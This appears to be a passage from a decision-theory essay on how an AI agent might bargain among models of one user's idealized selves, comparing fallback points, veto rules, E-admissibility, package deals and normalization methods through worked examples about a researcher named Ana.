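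This is consistent with Nash's independence axiom, even though the station is the kind of option that shouldn't matter, because the axiom only compares bargains that have the same fallback. When the agent computes the fallback from the options, removing an option can also change the fallback, so the procedure as a whole lacks the independence that Nash's solution has on its own.

The woman with the penitent self fares worse. An ordinary life, seclusion and penance are all on the frontier, and the majority self values penance at −10,000, so the worst case is (−10,000, 0). From there, each percentage point added to the probability of seclusion lowers the majority self's gain by about 0.01% and raises the penitent self's gain by at least 1%. Even with the majority self weighted 99 to 1, the penitent self's increase slightly outweighs the majority self's decrease at every probability, so the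 Nash solution is seclusion for certain.

With random dictatorship as the fallback, the chance of seclusion was only 2%. The lottery multiplies the penance by the 1% chance that the penitent self wins, whereas the worst case counts it in full. So if the fanatics' threat is alarming when the fallback is random dictatorship, it is more alarming when the fallback is the worst case.

In the frontier version, the fallback and the bargain also jump at ties. When Ana's self A is indifferent between the two laboratories, the distant one is off the frontier, because the nearby one is as good for self A and 30 units better for self B. The fallback is then (0, 30) and the bargain is (70, 65). If self A prefers the distant laboratory by even a hundredth of a unit, that laboratory joins the frontier, the fallback drops to (0, 0), and the bargain returns to (80, 60).

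The worst case over all options doesn't have this problem, because the distant laboratory is available throughout and the fallback stays at (0, 0). But this version lets options that nobody wants affect the bargain. Ana's agent can prevent that by taking the worst case over the frontier only, but then a tiny change in what counts as an unwanted option can move the fallback. A tolerance might help, so that an option joins the frontier only if it offers some self a noticeable gain, though someone would have to decide how large a gain is noticeable.

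Vartiainen tries to derive the reference point from the options less arbitrarily. His method picks two feasible outcomes together, a solution and a reference point that is no better for either party, to maximize the product of the two parties' gains from the reference point to the solution. For Ana this again selects the joint project, now measured from a lottery between her present life and inaction, which is at least possible. But the method doesn't solve Abdullah's problem. Adding the rat proposal switches the selection from the disease project to the cash transfers, because pairing the cash transfers with the rats gives the largest product. Vartiainen also points out that there are many reference functions and that the choice among them affects the solution.

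### When the worst case is very deep

A more capable agent can usually do more harm. One that can only book train tickets can't hurt Ana much, but one with access to her bank account, email and medical records could ruin her. If the worst case covers everything the agent could do, it gets worse as the agent gets more powerful, even if the agent would never do anything so harmful.

To see the effect, it helps to rewrite the Nash product. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, maximizing the weighted product of gains is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of their logarithms:

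wA log(uA − dA) + wB log(uB − dB)

Let self A's worst case be DA units below zero and self B's be DB units below zero, where zero is somewhere among the outcomes Ana might really get. Self A's gain is then DA + uA, and its logarithm splits into two parts:

log(DA + uA) = log DA + log(1 + uA/DA)

The first part is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. In the second part, uA is small compared with DA when the worst case is deep, and the logarithm of 1 plus a small number is close to that number. If self A's worst case is −1,000, a year of research contributes 0.095 exactly and 0.1 by this approximation. Doing the same for self B and dropping the constants leaves

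(wA/DA) × uA + (wB/DB) × uB

So the Nash solution comes close to maximizing a weighted sum in which each self's weight is divided by the depth of its worst case. The sum still doesn't require a common scale, because changing self B's units would multiply uB and DB by the same factor.

Suppose the worst the agent could do is worth −1,000 to self A, who would lose her research, and −10,000 to self B, whose children would be harmed. Dividing each self's utilities by the size of her worst-case loss gives self A ten times self B's influence. A year of research then scores 10 × 100 + 0 = 1,000, the joint project scores 10 × 80 + 60 = 860, and a year with the family scores 100. The exact products give the same ranking, with 11.0 million for research, about 10.9 million for the joint project and 10.1 million for the family. No lottery beats a year of research, so self A gets everything.

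| Worst case | Influence of A to B | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| (−1,000, −1,000) | 1 to 1 | c: joint project |
| (−1,000, −10,000) | 10 to 1 | a: research |
| (−10,000, −1,000) | 1 to 10 | b: family |

Ana's options and her selves' feelings about them are the same in every row. Only the worst cases differ, and her agent isn't going to cause any of them. The bargain still results in the joint project as long as self B's worst case is between about half and three times as bad as self A's. Outside that range, the self with more to fear loses all its influence over how she spends the year.

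This is because most of the gain over a very bad fallback comes from avoiding the fallback itself. Any sensible option spares self B a loss of 10,000 units, so the 100-unit difference between a year of research and a year with the family is only about 1% of self B's gain. For self A, the same choice makes a difference of about 10% of its gain.

Using the worst case as the fallback makes the bargain less cautious, though someone might choose it in order to be careful. It doesn't make any catastrophe less likely, because the bargain also avoids outcomes that are catastrophic for both selves under any of the other fallbacks. And it weakens the Nash solution's preference for options that are reasonably good for every party, which is itself a kind of caution.

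Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate that preference with two acts. One has an expected value of 1.5 on each of two theories, and the other has 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. With a fallback of (0, 0), the product of the gains over the fallback is 2.25 for the even act and 2 for the uneven one, an advantage of 12.5%. With a fallback of (−100, −100), the advantage shrinks to about 0.002%, so an uneven act with a very slightly higher total would win.

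Measuring over the frontier partly solves the problem. It leaves out any disaster that both selves would trade for something else the agent could do, which probably covers most of the harm an agent with Ana's passwords could cause. But it still includes a disaster that one self wants, such as the penance.

Using the worst case as the fallback also doesn't help when there is no worst case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the available utilities are bounded, but if an agent could always make matters a little worse for self B, there might be no lowest point. Someone would then have to choose a cutoff for each self, and if the cutoffs are low enough, their ratio determines how Ana spends her year.

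## How cautious bargaining is, compared with dominance and E-admissibility

Instead of bargaining, Ana's agent could leave her life alone until both her selves want the same change, or it could accept any option that has a good enough case on some reasonable view of her values. Policies like these differ in conservatism, the degree to which a rule keeps a named default when the selves disagree. Whether bargaining is more conservative than either policy depends mostly on its fallback.

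### Four rules without a bargain

The strictest policy, here called the first-choice rule, is to act only on an option that every self ranks first and otherwise to keep the default.

The unanimous-improvement rule requires less. The agent may leave the default for any option that dominates it, meaning that no self ranks the option below the default and at least one ranks it above. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, worked out a similar rule for an investor who can't settle on a single forecast. The investor prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher on every forecast he takes seriously. Often he will prefer neither, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption that the investor stays with the status quo unless he prefers the alternative. With selves in place of forecasts, this is the unanimous-improvement rule, except that Bewley's investor also stays with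 the status quo if even one forecast ranks the two gambles equally.

Some rules are even more cautious. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives a medical example. Under its rule, a new treatment that is slightly better than the established one in every scenario may still not replace it if the established treatment's value varies between scenarios.

Maximality has no default. It permits every option unless some single alternative is better for every self.

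The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility (the E stands for expectation) in 1974, as he recalls in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*. An option is E-admissible if it is best under at least one admissible way of evaluating the options. For Ana, the admissible evaluations could be just self A's utilities and self B's, or could also include weighted mixtures of the two.

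Every E-admissible option is also maximal, but some maximal options aren't E-admissible. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains why. A maximal option has to be at least as good as each rival under some evaluation, which can differ from rival to rival, while an E-admissible option has to be at least as good as all its rivals under the same evaluation.

### What each rule lets Ana's agent do

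In this example, the default is inaction (n), which lets Ana's research commitments lapse and leaves her with a life worth (20, 50). The agent can instead arrange a year of research (a), a year with her family (b), or the joint project (c), which is worth (80, 60). We leave lotteries aside for now.

Self A ranks a year of research (a) first and self B ranks a year with the family (b) first, so the first-choice rule selects nothing and n stands. The unanimous-improvement rule permits only the joint project (c), because a would take self B from 50 to 0 and b would take self A from 20 to 0. Maximality permits a, b and c, and excludes n because both selves prefer c to it.

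E-admissibility also excludes n. It permits a and b because each is best for one self, but the joint project isn't best for either. If mixtures count, and self A's utilities have weight w, the scores are

a: 100w  b: 100(1 − w)  c: 60 + 20w

The joint project scores highest whenever w is between a third and three quarters. Inaction scores 50 − 30w, which is always lower than c.

Without the mixtures, then, the agent could give either self everything it wanted but couldn't arrange the project that both selves rate highly, which would be strange. Levi's theory includes mixtures, though Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues acknowledge in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the corresponding requirement for sets of probabilities is controversial. A mixture can represent a weighting of the two selves that Ana might reasonably adopt, even if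 no self holds the mixed values, and she has no obvious reason to rule out every weighting except the two most extreme.

Counting all the mixtures doesn't require a common scale either. Doubling self A's units has the same effect as giving self A more weight, and every weighting is already counted. If the agent counted only mixtures with between 40% and 60% of the weight on self A, c would be the only E-admissible option. But changing the units would change which mixtures fall in that range, so the agent would have to justify the scales first.

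Without the joint project, the unanimous-improvement rule keeps n (inaction), because a and b each make one self worse off. Maximality permits a, b and n, since neither a nor b is better than n for both selves. E-admissibility with mixtures still excludes n. For n to score higher than b, self A must have more than about 71% of the weight, and for n to score higher than a, self A must have less than about 38%. No weighting meets both conditions.

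Both selves rank n second among a, b and n, just as they rank c second among a, b and c. The order of each self's preferences therefore doesn't show that c is a good compromise and n is a poor one. Levi argues more generally that comparing options two at a time isn't always enough to evaluate a choice, and he illustrates this with the difference between options that are second worst and options that aren't.

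If the agent can use lotteries, n is no longer maximal, because a 35% chance of a and a 65% chance of b is worth (35, 65), which both selves prefer to n. Schervish and colleagues cite the statistician Peter Walley's theorem that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when lotteries are available and the set of evaluations includes its boundary. They extend the result to open sets, such as the set of evaluations that give each self some weight, as long as there are finitely many options to mix.

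| Rule | a, b, c and n, no lotteries | a, b and n, no lotteries | a, b and n, with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice of every self | n | n | n |
| Unanimous improvement on n | c | n | any a–b lottery with a 20–50% chance of a, among others |
| Maximality | a, b, c | a, b, n | any a–b lottery |
| E-admissibility with mixtures | a, b, c | a, b | any a–b lottery |
| Largest product of gains over n | c | n | 35% chance of a |

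(In the last column, "any a–b lottery" includes a and b themselves.)

The last row is Nash's rule with inaction as the fallback. Once lotteries are available, the agent acts under this rule even though the two selves disagree completely about which year is better. Nash's rule also picks a single lottery, while the unanimous-improvement rule allows a wide range and leaves the agent to choose.

How cautious bargaining is here depends on whether Ana accepts deciding by chance. If she finds it unacceptable to decide a year of her life with a weighted coin, then without the joint project, both bargaining and the unanimous-improvement rule leave her with n.

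### Where a bias towards inaction comes from

E-admissibility can exclude an option that looks like the safe choice. Schervish and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Ana's choice between a, b and n. One gamble pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second. Another pays the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 in either state. The probability of the first state is between 25% and 75%. The sure 0.4 is maximal, because neither gamble beats it at every probability in that range. But it isn't E-admissible, because at each probability at least one of the gambles is worth 0.5 or more.

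A more pessimistic rule, Γ-maximin, chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. It picks the sure 0.4, since either gamble might be worth only 0.25. For Ana's selves, it would pick inaction when neither the joint project nor a lottery is available, because inaction gives each self at least 20, whereas a and b each give one self 0. This comparison does need a common scale, because it treats self A's 20 as better than self B's 0.

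Levi also considers security, but only after E-admissibility. Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, describe his theory as lexicographic, with considerations such as security helping to choose among the E-admissible options. Without the joint project, Ana's inaction is not E-admissible, so security cannot make it permissible.

If the default, inaction, were worth (55, 55), it would be E-admissible, because at equal weights it would score 55, against 50 for a and for b. Security would also rank it above both. If inaction were instead worth (−10, 120), it would still be E-admissible, as self B's favourite, but security would rank it below a and b because its worst result, −10, is lower than either of theirs.

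E-admissibility therefore has no bias towards inaction of its own. Such a bias comes from naming a default, as the unanimous-improvement rule does, or from adding a second-stage rule like security when doing nothing is the safest option.

Bewley acknowledges that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality" but an extra assumption consistent with it. A person who can't compare a new plan with his present one would be just as rational to switch as to stay.

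In Bewley's theory, someone who rejects a new alternative carries on with his previous plans, so the default isn't idleness either. Bewley offers three versions. In the first, an alternative counts as new if the person had given it no chance of arising, and the default is whatever he was planning before it arose. In the second, the person chooses a plan for his whole life at the outset, and that plan takes up new alternatives only if every plan that ignored them would be dominated. In the third and loosest, Bewley concedes that nobody can plan a whole life. People keep making approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge that necessary for an improvement.

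Ana had planned to renew her research commitments, so under any of these versions her default would be closer to her present life (60, 10) than to inaction (20, 50). Someone who wants the agent to do nothing in a deadlock therefore needs an argument other than Bewley's.

### Bargaining with a veto

A bargain that starts from the status quo leaves it in almost exactly the same cases as the unanimous-improvement rule does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noted that no agreement may leave a party below the fallback, so each self can block any change to Ana's present life that would make that self worse off. The bargain therefore departs from her present life only if some option or lottery is a unanimous improvement.

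The exception is a change that benefits one self and leaves the other no better or worse off. The product of their gains is then zero whether or not the agent acts, so it gives the agent no reason to act. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that some outcome benefits everyone. An agent that faced such a change could add the rule that it never refuses to benefit one self when doing so doesn't harm the other.

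If the fallback isn't the present, a self can lose its veto over changes to the present. Suppose Ana already spends most of her spare time with her family and her present life is worth (10, 75), while everything else stays the same. Bargaining from this status quo gives (30, 85), from a 37.5% chance of the joint project and a 62.5% chance of a year with her family. Bargaining from any other fallback leaves self B with less than it has now.

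| Fallback | Bargain | Change for self A | Change for self B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (10, 75) | (30, 85) | +20 | +10 |
| Inaction (20, 50) | (60, 70) | +50 | −5 |
| Random dictatorship (50, 50) | (75, 62.5) | +65 | −12.5 |
| Worst case (0, 0) | (80, 60) | +70 | −15 |

The worst-case fallback protects self B the least here. It measures self B's gain from 0, so the 75 units that self B already has don't entitle it to anything.

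If self B had only 1% of the weight, bargaining from the status quo would still give it 75.2, slightly more than it has now, while bargaining from the worst case would give it 3. The weights determine how the selves divide what they gain, but under the status quo fallback even a self with very little weight can stop the agent from reducing what it already has. Ana gives up a lot for this veto if self B is a doubtful model of what she would want, but it protects her well if self B is right.

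Conservatism in this sense also depends on how good the default is. Without the joint project, bargaining from a default of (55, 55) would leave it in place, because no lottery between a and b gives both selves more. If the default is (20, 50), the same procedure leads to an immediate change. An agent that bargains from the present is therefore conservative about lives that are already efficient but quite willing to change inefficient ones.

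### How vetoes make history matter

In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth models some systems as committees in which every member has a veto. Such a committee has no single utility function, but it can still avoid trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. The drawback is that its choices depend on where it starts and what it has already accepted.

Ana's case illustrates this with three starting points and the same selves and options each time. Without the joint project or lotteries, if she starts with a year of research, she keeps it, because self A vetoes everything else. If she starts with a year at home, she keeps that, because self B vetoes everything else. If she starts at (20, 50), she stays there.

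The outcome also depends on the order in which options arrive. Suppose the agent starts from inaction and first hears of a lottery with a 30% chance of the joint project and a 70% chance of a year with the family. The lottery is worth 24 to self A and 88 to self B, so both accept. When the joint project becomes available for certain, self B refuses it, because 60 is less than 88. If the joint project had come first, both selves would have accepted it, and self A would then have refused the lottery.

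If the agent bargained over both offers together, their order would no longer matter. With inaction as the fallback, it would choose the lottery worth (60, 70) whichever offer it heard of first, provided it could also mix the joint project with a year at home. But if it bargains after each offer and treats the latest result as the new status quo, the order matters again.

Bewley accepts that in his theory, knowing a person's preferences isn't enough to predict his decisions. He grants that this may look like a defect, but he suspects that the indeterminacy is real and important. The usual worry about incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit them. A person might accept B minus a little money in place of A, then C in place of B, then A in place of C, and lose a little on every round. Inertia prevents this, because he gives up what he has only when he prefers the new option, and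 those preferences can't form a circle.

An agent that may choose any maximal option has a similar problem. It could accept a change worth (1, −10), which is permissible because self A gains, and then one worth (−10, 1), permissible because self B gains. Both selves would end up 9 units worse off. E-admissibility with mixtures would also allow each step. Ana's agent needs some way to remember what it has already asked of each self, and a veto is a simple way to do this.

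### Package deals

The same veto can stop the agent from making two changes that would together benefit both selves. Ana could attend an early laboratory meeting on Tuesdays, which is worth (10, −1) relative to her present life. She could also stop answering work messages after dinner, which is worth (−1, 10). If the agent considers each change separately, self B vetoes the first and self A vetoes the second. If it proposes them as a package, worth (9, 9), both selves accept.

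Bargaining from the status quo has the same result here as the unanimous-improvement rule. Neither change can pass alone, with or without a lottery, because any chance of the meeting makes self B worse off. With the worst-case fallback, separate bargains recommend a coin toss for each change, so the two decisions together have an expected value of (4.5, 4.5). That is better than the status quo but only half as good as the package.

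An agent that added up the selves' utilities with equal weights would accept each change on its own, because the gain of 10 is larger than the loss of 1. It would reach (9, 9) without needing the package or looking ahead, but it would have to assume that self A's units are comparable with self B's.

The same thing happened with Jenny's donation and her choice about killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable theory should give much the same advice whether a person describes her situation as one large decision or several small ones. Nash's solution fails this test because its advice depends on the size of the decision, and they see no principled way to choose that size. They find that maximizing expected value has no directly corresponding problem, provided the moral theories treat the separate issues as independent.

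A default makes this problem look like caution. Someone who sees Ana's agent refuse both changes might conclude that her selves disagree too deeply for any change, when the problem is that the agent never considered the two proposals together.

### How large should a decision be?

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of a decision needn't be arbitrary. A theory of what to do under moral uncertainty is for someone trying to decide, so her options are the plans she can decide on now. They call this decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of one donation and one answer to the question about killing, so she should treat the four combinations as her options. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless perhaps she knows she is about to die.

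This works well for Ana's meeting and her evenings, since anyone could consider both at once. Its meaning is less clear for larger packages. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't try to define exactly when someone is able to decide on a plan. Ana might manage a plan for next month, while her agent could compare thousands of plans for the next ten years. If the agent's abilities set the size of the decision, a more capable agent will find more packages that both selves accept, and it will leave the status quo more often under the same rule. If Ana's abilities set the size, the agent must pass up packages it can see would benefit both selves.

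It seems reasonable for the agent to search more widely than Ana could, then present a package that she can consider as a whole. She has to live with the plan and should be able to understand what she is giving up for what, which is some reason to use her abilities instead. But a person can authorize a plan without working out every part of it, as people do when they hire an architect.

Decisionism also can't combine a change with one that nobody has foreseen. If the laboratory proposes the Tuesday meeting in March and the idea of quiet evenings first comes up in June, the agent can't offer the two as a package in March.

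The selves could deal with this by agreeing on a policy in advance. Suppose they expect many small changes, each equally likely to be worth (10, −1) or (−1, 10). Accepting all of them has an expected value of (4.5, 4.5) per change, so both selves would agree to that policy before knowing which changes will come up. Ana can decide on such a policy now, so it is one of her options by Kaczmarek and colleagues' standard. Selves with a veto over everything would therefore have reason to give up that veto for routine decisions.

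The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a related argument about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They thought the rules should be chosen unanimously, but that people could agree to rules that let later decisions pass with less support. They also discussed how voters trade support across issues, as self A and self B do when they accept the package.

### Should "no" count for more than "yes"?

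Buchanan and Tullock argued for unanimity because a decision can harm people who didn't agree to it. The more people a rule requires to agree, the less of this harm there is, and under unanimity there is none. But reaching a decision also takes more time and effort, because each person can hold out for better terms. The best rule for a given kind of decision keeps the total of the two burdens low, so it will often require less than unanimity.

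Unanimity would be easier to reach among one person's simulated selves than in a legislature, because the selves may need very little time to negotiate and whoever runs the simulation can stop them from bluffing. But an outvoted self has no life of its own that a decision could harm, which weakens the case for requiring unanimity. The strongest remaining reason for caution is that a model of Ana's idealized values may be wrong, and her agent could do damage that it can't undo. If each self has a veto, one faulty model can't authorize a harmful change by itself, though it can block a good one.

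Yudkowsky builds a preference for caution into coherent extrapolated volition. He writes that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", and that the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

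Suppose, in his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant idealized selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify preventing them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky requires much less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into one. This asymmetry is not a preference for inaction, since the AI in the cheesecake case has to intervene to prevent something. Self B's objection to one particular project rules out only a narrow range of futures. A veto over every departure from Ana's present life fits that description much less well, because it lets one self confine her to a small set of futures close to the one she is already in.

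Yudkowsky's "no" is also weaker than a veto. He thinks of agreement and disagreement as matters of degree, and muddled opposition counts for less. Under the status quo fallback, by contrast, a self with 1% of the weight can block any change that would make it worse off. His reasons support giving extra weight to clear warnings about specific dangers, but not giving every self a veto over everything.

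The political scientist Douglas Rae challenged the case for unanimity in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He argued that a group can also harm people without their consent by failing to act, and that a unanimity rule doesn't protect them from this. Ana's case supports his argument. Her present life is worth 60 to self A, but if the agent does nothing and her commitments lapse, self A falls to 20 without having consented to the loss. If the agent then treats (20, 50) as a default that needs unanimity to change, self B can refuse to restore Ana's old life, because self B would get only 10 from it instead of 50.

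Rae's reply doesn't show that the agent should treat action and inaction equally in every case. If the agent can reconsider next week, waiting a few days to check a model of self A does little harm, while selling Ana's house based on that model could be hard to reverse. But the argument for waiting depends on those facts, so it fails when the laboratory will give Ana's place to someone else on Friday.

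In Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should leave a question to people if their extrapolated wishes don't cohere on it, as might happen with the best pizza topping. But the same entry also describes two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a kind that both would like. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and decide who wins by a coin toss or something similar. Bringing nothing because they disagree would be a poor way to help. Ana's agent is often in a similar position, because her year will pass whether or not her selves agree on how to spend it.

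The entry also describes a way to keep a veto out of the bargaining. In Yudkowsky's scheme for humankind, the AI first works out a result for everyone. The project's contributors, represented by their extrapolated wishes, then get a single up-or-down vote on the result and cannot amend it. The AI removes any strategic thought about what a refusal might bring, so the vote is only about whether the result is too horrible to allow. If the result fails the vote, the AI tries a revised extrapolation, and if that fails too, it shuts down safely.

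Ana's agent could bargain from the worst case and then ask each self whether it can tolerate the result. When her present life is worth (10, 75), self B could stop a plan it found unbearable, but it couldn't use its 75 units to bargain for better terms. If self B can tolerate 60, the joint project goes ahead. If a self refused, the agent would still need a default, and a safe shutdown isn't neutral for Ana, because her commitments would lapse while the agent was off.

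## Ways to avoid choosing a single fallback

Each of the main fallbacks either favours one of Ana's selves for a doubtful reason or lets an irrelevant option change the outcome of the bargain. Her agent might therefore use a method that has no fallback, let the selves choose the fallback together, average several fallbacks, or ask Ana.

### Rankings in place of gains

Bargaining needs a fallback to measure gains from, so a method that uses only rankings can do without one. *Fallback Bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes such a method. Despite its name, it has no disagreement point, since "falling back" here means moving down a ranking. Each party ranks all the options. The parties start by accepting only their first choices, then add their second choices, and continue in step until they all accept some option. Suppose self A's first choice is a year of research, self B's is a year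 with the family, and both rank a joint project second. The joint project is the outcome because it is the first option they both accept.

De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, apply the same rule to a single person torn between two criteria, such as the price and size of an apartment. They treat each criterion as an inner self. Each self scores an option by the number of options it ranks below that one, and the person chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

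They use this model to explain two habits often seen in experiments. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose one in the middle. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the originals makes people more likely to choose that original. Suppose Ana's only options are a and b. Each scores 1 for one self and 0 for the other, so they tie. Now Ana finds a second laboratory that both selves consider slightly worse than the first.

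| Option | Score for self A | Score for self B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at the first laboratory | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Research at the second laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year with the family | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ana now spends the year on research because of a laboratory that neither self would choose. De Clippel and Eliaz count such choices as violations of rationality, so their model may describe people well without being good advice for an agent.

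The agent could ignore any option that both selves rank below some other option, which would restore the tie. But the scores also depend on how finely the agent divides the remaining options. If it lists three ways of spending the year with her family that differ only by a day or two of research, one of the three will win.

Ranking also ignores the selves' weights and how strong their preferences are. The woman with the penitent self would live in seclusion for certain, because both her selves rank it second, even though one of them has only 1% of the weight. One advantage of ranking is that splitting a self into identical copies doesn't change the result.

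Suppose the joint project is unavailable and the agent lists Ana's present life and inaction as options alongside a and b. Her present life and inaction then tie for the highest lower score, so the agent still has to choose between them, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

### Adding up utilities

The agent could instead put both selves' utilities on a common scale and choose the option with the highest weighted total. The units can affect the choice, but the zero point can't, because adding a constant to all of one self's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount.

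*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) proposes a weighted average of this kind for people whose values change over their lives. In one example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her current values, but police work would gradually change them. Pettigrew supposes that police work would fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her current ones. This supposition requires a comparison between two selves, and he devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible.

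One way to get a common scale is to make the difference in utility between the best and worst options the same for every self. Another is to equalize the variance of each self's utilities across the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss both methods for moral theories. If the two jobs are Aneri's only options, equalizing the ranges makes the better job worth 1 and the worse job worth 0 under each set of values, so the slight advantage of police work disappears.

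Ana's selves both have a range of 100 over a, b and c. With equal weights, c has a total of 140 and the others have 100, so c wins. Without c, every lottery between a and b has the same total, so the method doesn't favor any of them. If self A's weight rises to 51%, still without c, Ana spends the whole year on research.

The result now depends on which options are in the set, as the result of a bargain depended on the fallback. Suppose the set includes death for the patient who will die without treatment. The self with 99% of the weight values death at −100, which gives its utilities a range of 101. The other self's utilities have a range of 1. After rescaling, choosing the first treatment over the second adds 0.99 × 1/101, or about 0.0098, to the total through the majority self and subtracts 0.01 through the minority self. The agent therefore chooses the second treatment, which the minority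 self prefers, as it did when inaction was the fallback.

Leaving out options that aren't on the Pareto frontier removes death and gives the majority self its preferred treatment. It doesn't help with the remote research station, which is on the frontier. Under range normalization, the joint project narrowly wins when self B values the station at −200. At −210, Ana spends the year on research at home instead, so self B loses the joint project by disliking the station more.

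Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention broader versions that measure the spread over all possible options, so that the spread doesn't change when a new option becomes available. Using them requires deciding which options are possible for Ana. If these include the worst things a powerful agent could do to her, those disasters would affect the selves' influence much as they do when the fallback is an extremely bad worst case.

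### A different bargaining solution

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative to Nash's, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, but those gains are still measured from a disagreement point. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) measures the most each party could get only over outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, so that point also limits each party's maximum.

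From Ana's status quo of (60, 10), self A could get at most 96.7 and self B at most 70. Giving each about 65% of its largest possible gain leads to (83.7, 48.8). From inaction, at (20, 50), the same method leads to (55.3, 72.3). Switching the fallback from the status quo to inaction lowers self A's outcome by about 28 units, compared with 20 under Nash's solution. In this case, the method is more sensitive to the fallback than Nash's solution because it doesn't select the bend in the frontier where the joint project lies.

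### Bargaining over the fallback

The selves might bargain over the fallback as well as over Ana's year, but that bargain would need a fallback of its own. Suppose the joint project is unavailable. Self A wants the status quo as the fallback, which leads to (75, 25), and self B wants inaction, which leads to (35, 65). Whichever of these applies if they fail to agree, the self who prefers it has no reason to give way. If it is the status quo, for example, self A already has 75. A further bargain over what should happen if they fail to agree would have the same problem, and so on without end.

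One way to limit the regress is to rule out some candidates. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor tries this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, starting from a solution called the CoCo value. In a two-party version, each side chooses what it will do if negotiations fail, and they then split the gains from avoiding that result. This rewards threats, because a party that gains the power to do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not doing it, even if it has no wish to do it.

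Diffractor would require each party's actions after bargaining breaks down to be a best response to the other's. A party then couldn't base the fallback on a threat it would regret carrying out. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties may follow a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from it.

This applies only if Ana's selves have separate powers. Suppose self A controls where she works and self B controls where she lives, and both get 0 if the two places are in different cities. Working and living near the laboratory gives (60, 10), and working and living near her family gives (20, 50). Neither self would gain by changing its own choice in either arrangement, so both arrangements are equilibria, and so is any lottery between them that both selves can observe. The requirement rules out a threat to split her life between two cities, but it leaves the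 status quo, inaction and everything between them. Diffractor acknowledges that there are too many possible fallbacks and no obvious way to pick a fair one.

A commenter on Diffractor's post suggests bargaining over the fallback repeatedly, in the hope that the range of candidates shrinks each time. Once little was at stake, a party might let the other choose, or accept a random choice, because further calculation would take more effort than it was worth.

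Whether the range shrinks depends on how the selves update their fallbacks. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* relies on the property that Nash's solution stays the same when the fallback moves part of the way towards it. Suppose the selves start from the status quo and secure half the gains, moving the fallback from (60, 10) to (67.5, 17.5). The bargain is still (75, 25). If self B likewise secures half the gains from inaction, its proposal is still (35, 65). Repeating these steps never brings the two proposals closer together.

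A rule that combines the two proposals does better. The selves could agree that each gets at least what it would under whichever proposal is worse for it. That guarantees self A 35 and self B 25. Bargaining from (35, 25) leads to (55, 45) and leaves nothing to dispute. With the joint project, the proposals are (80, 60) and (60, 70), the guarantees are (60, 60), and the bargain is (70, 65).

The rule ends the regress in one round, but only if the list of candidates is fixed. Without the joint project, self A could nominate a period when Ana did almost nothing but research, worth (90, 0). That fallback leads to (95, 5), which lowers self B's guarantee to 5 and moves the final bargain from (55, 45) to (65, 35). Each self has a reason to nominate extreme fallbacks, so someone outside the bargain has to decide which ones to allow.

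### Averaging uncertain fallbacks

The agent may not know which fallback applies. If Ana's selves fail to agree, her commitments may renew automatically or lapse. The agent could give each possibility a probability and bargain from the expected result. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, study bargains of this kind.

If the status quo and inaction are equally likely, the average fallback is (40, 30). Without the joint project, each self gets half of the remaining 30 units, so the bargain is (55, 45). This is also the average of the two separate bargains, (75, 25) and (35, 65). The selves therefore expect the same result whether they settle now or wait to learn which fallback applies.

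Averaging the fallbacks before the calculation gives the same answer as averaging the results after it, but this depends on the frontier being straight, so that each self's result changes at a constant rate as the fallback changes.

The joint project makes the frontier bend, so the two methods give different results. Bargaining from (40, 30) leads to the joint project, at (80, 60), while the separate bargains average (70, 65). Self A would therefore rather settle now and self B would rather wait, which gives them a new dispute about when to bargain.

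Bossert and Peters explain a condition from this literature, disagreement point concavity, that rules out such disputes by requiring that no party expect a higher payoff from waiting than from settling now. Nash's solution fails the condition here, because self B expects 65 if it waits and gets 60 if it settles now. Under a rule that gives both selves equal gains, settling now from the average fallback gives about (73.3, 63.3) and waiting gives an average of about (67.1, 57.1), so both selves prefer to settle now. But equal gains are meaningful only if self A's units are comparable with self B's. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterizes a family of rules that includes both equal gains and Nash's solution. Choosing among these rules requires additional axioms, so accepting that the fallback is uncertain doesn't settle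 which rule to use.

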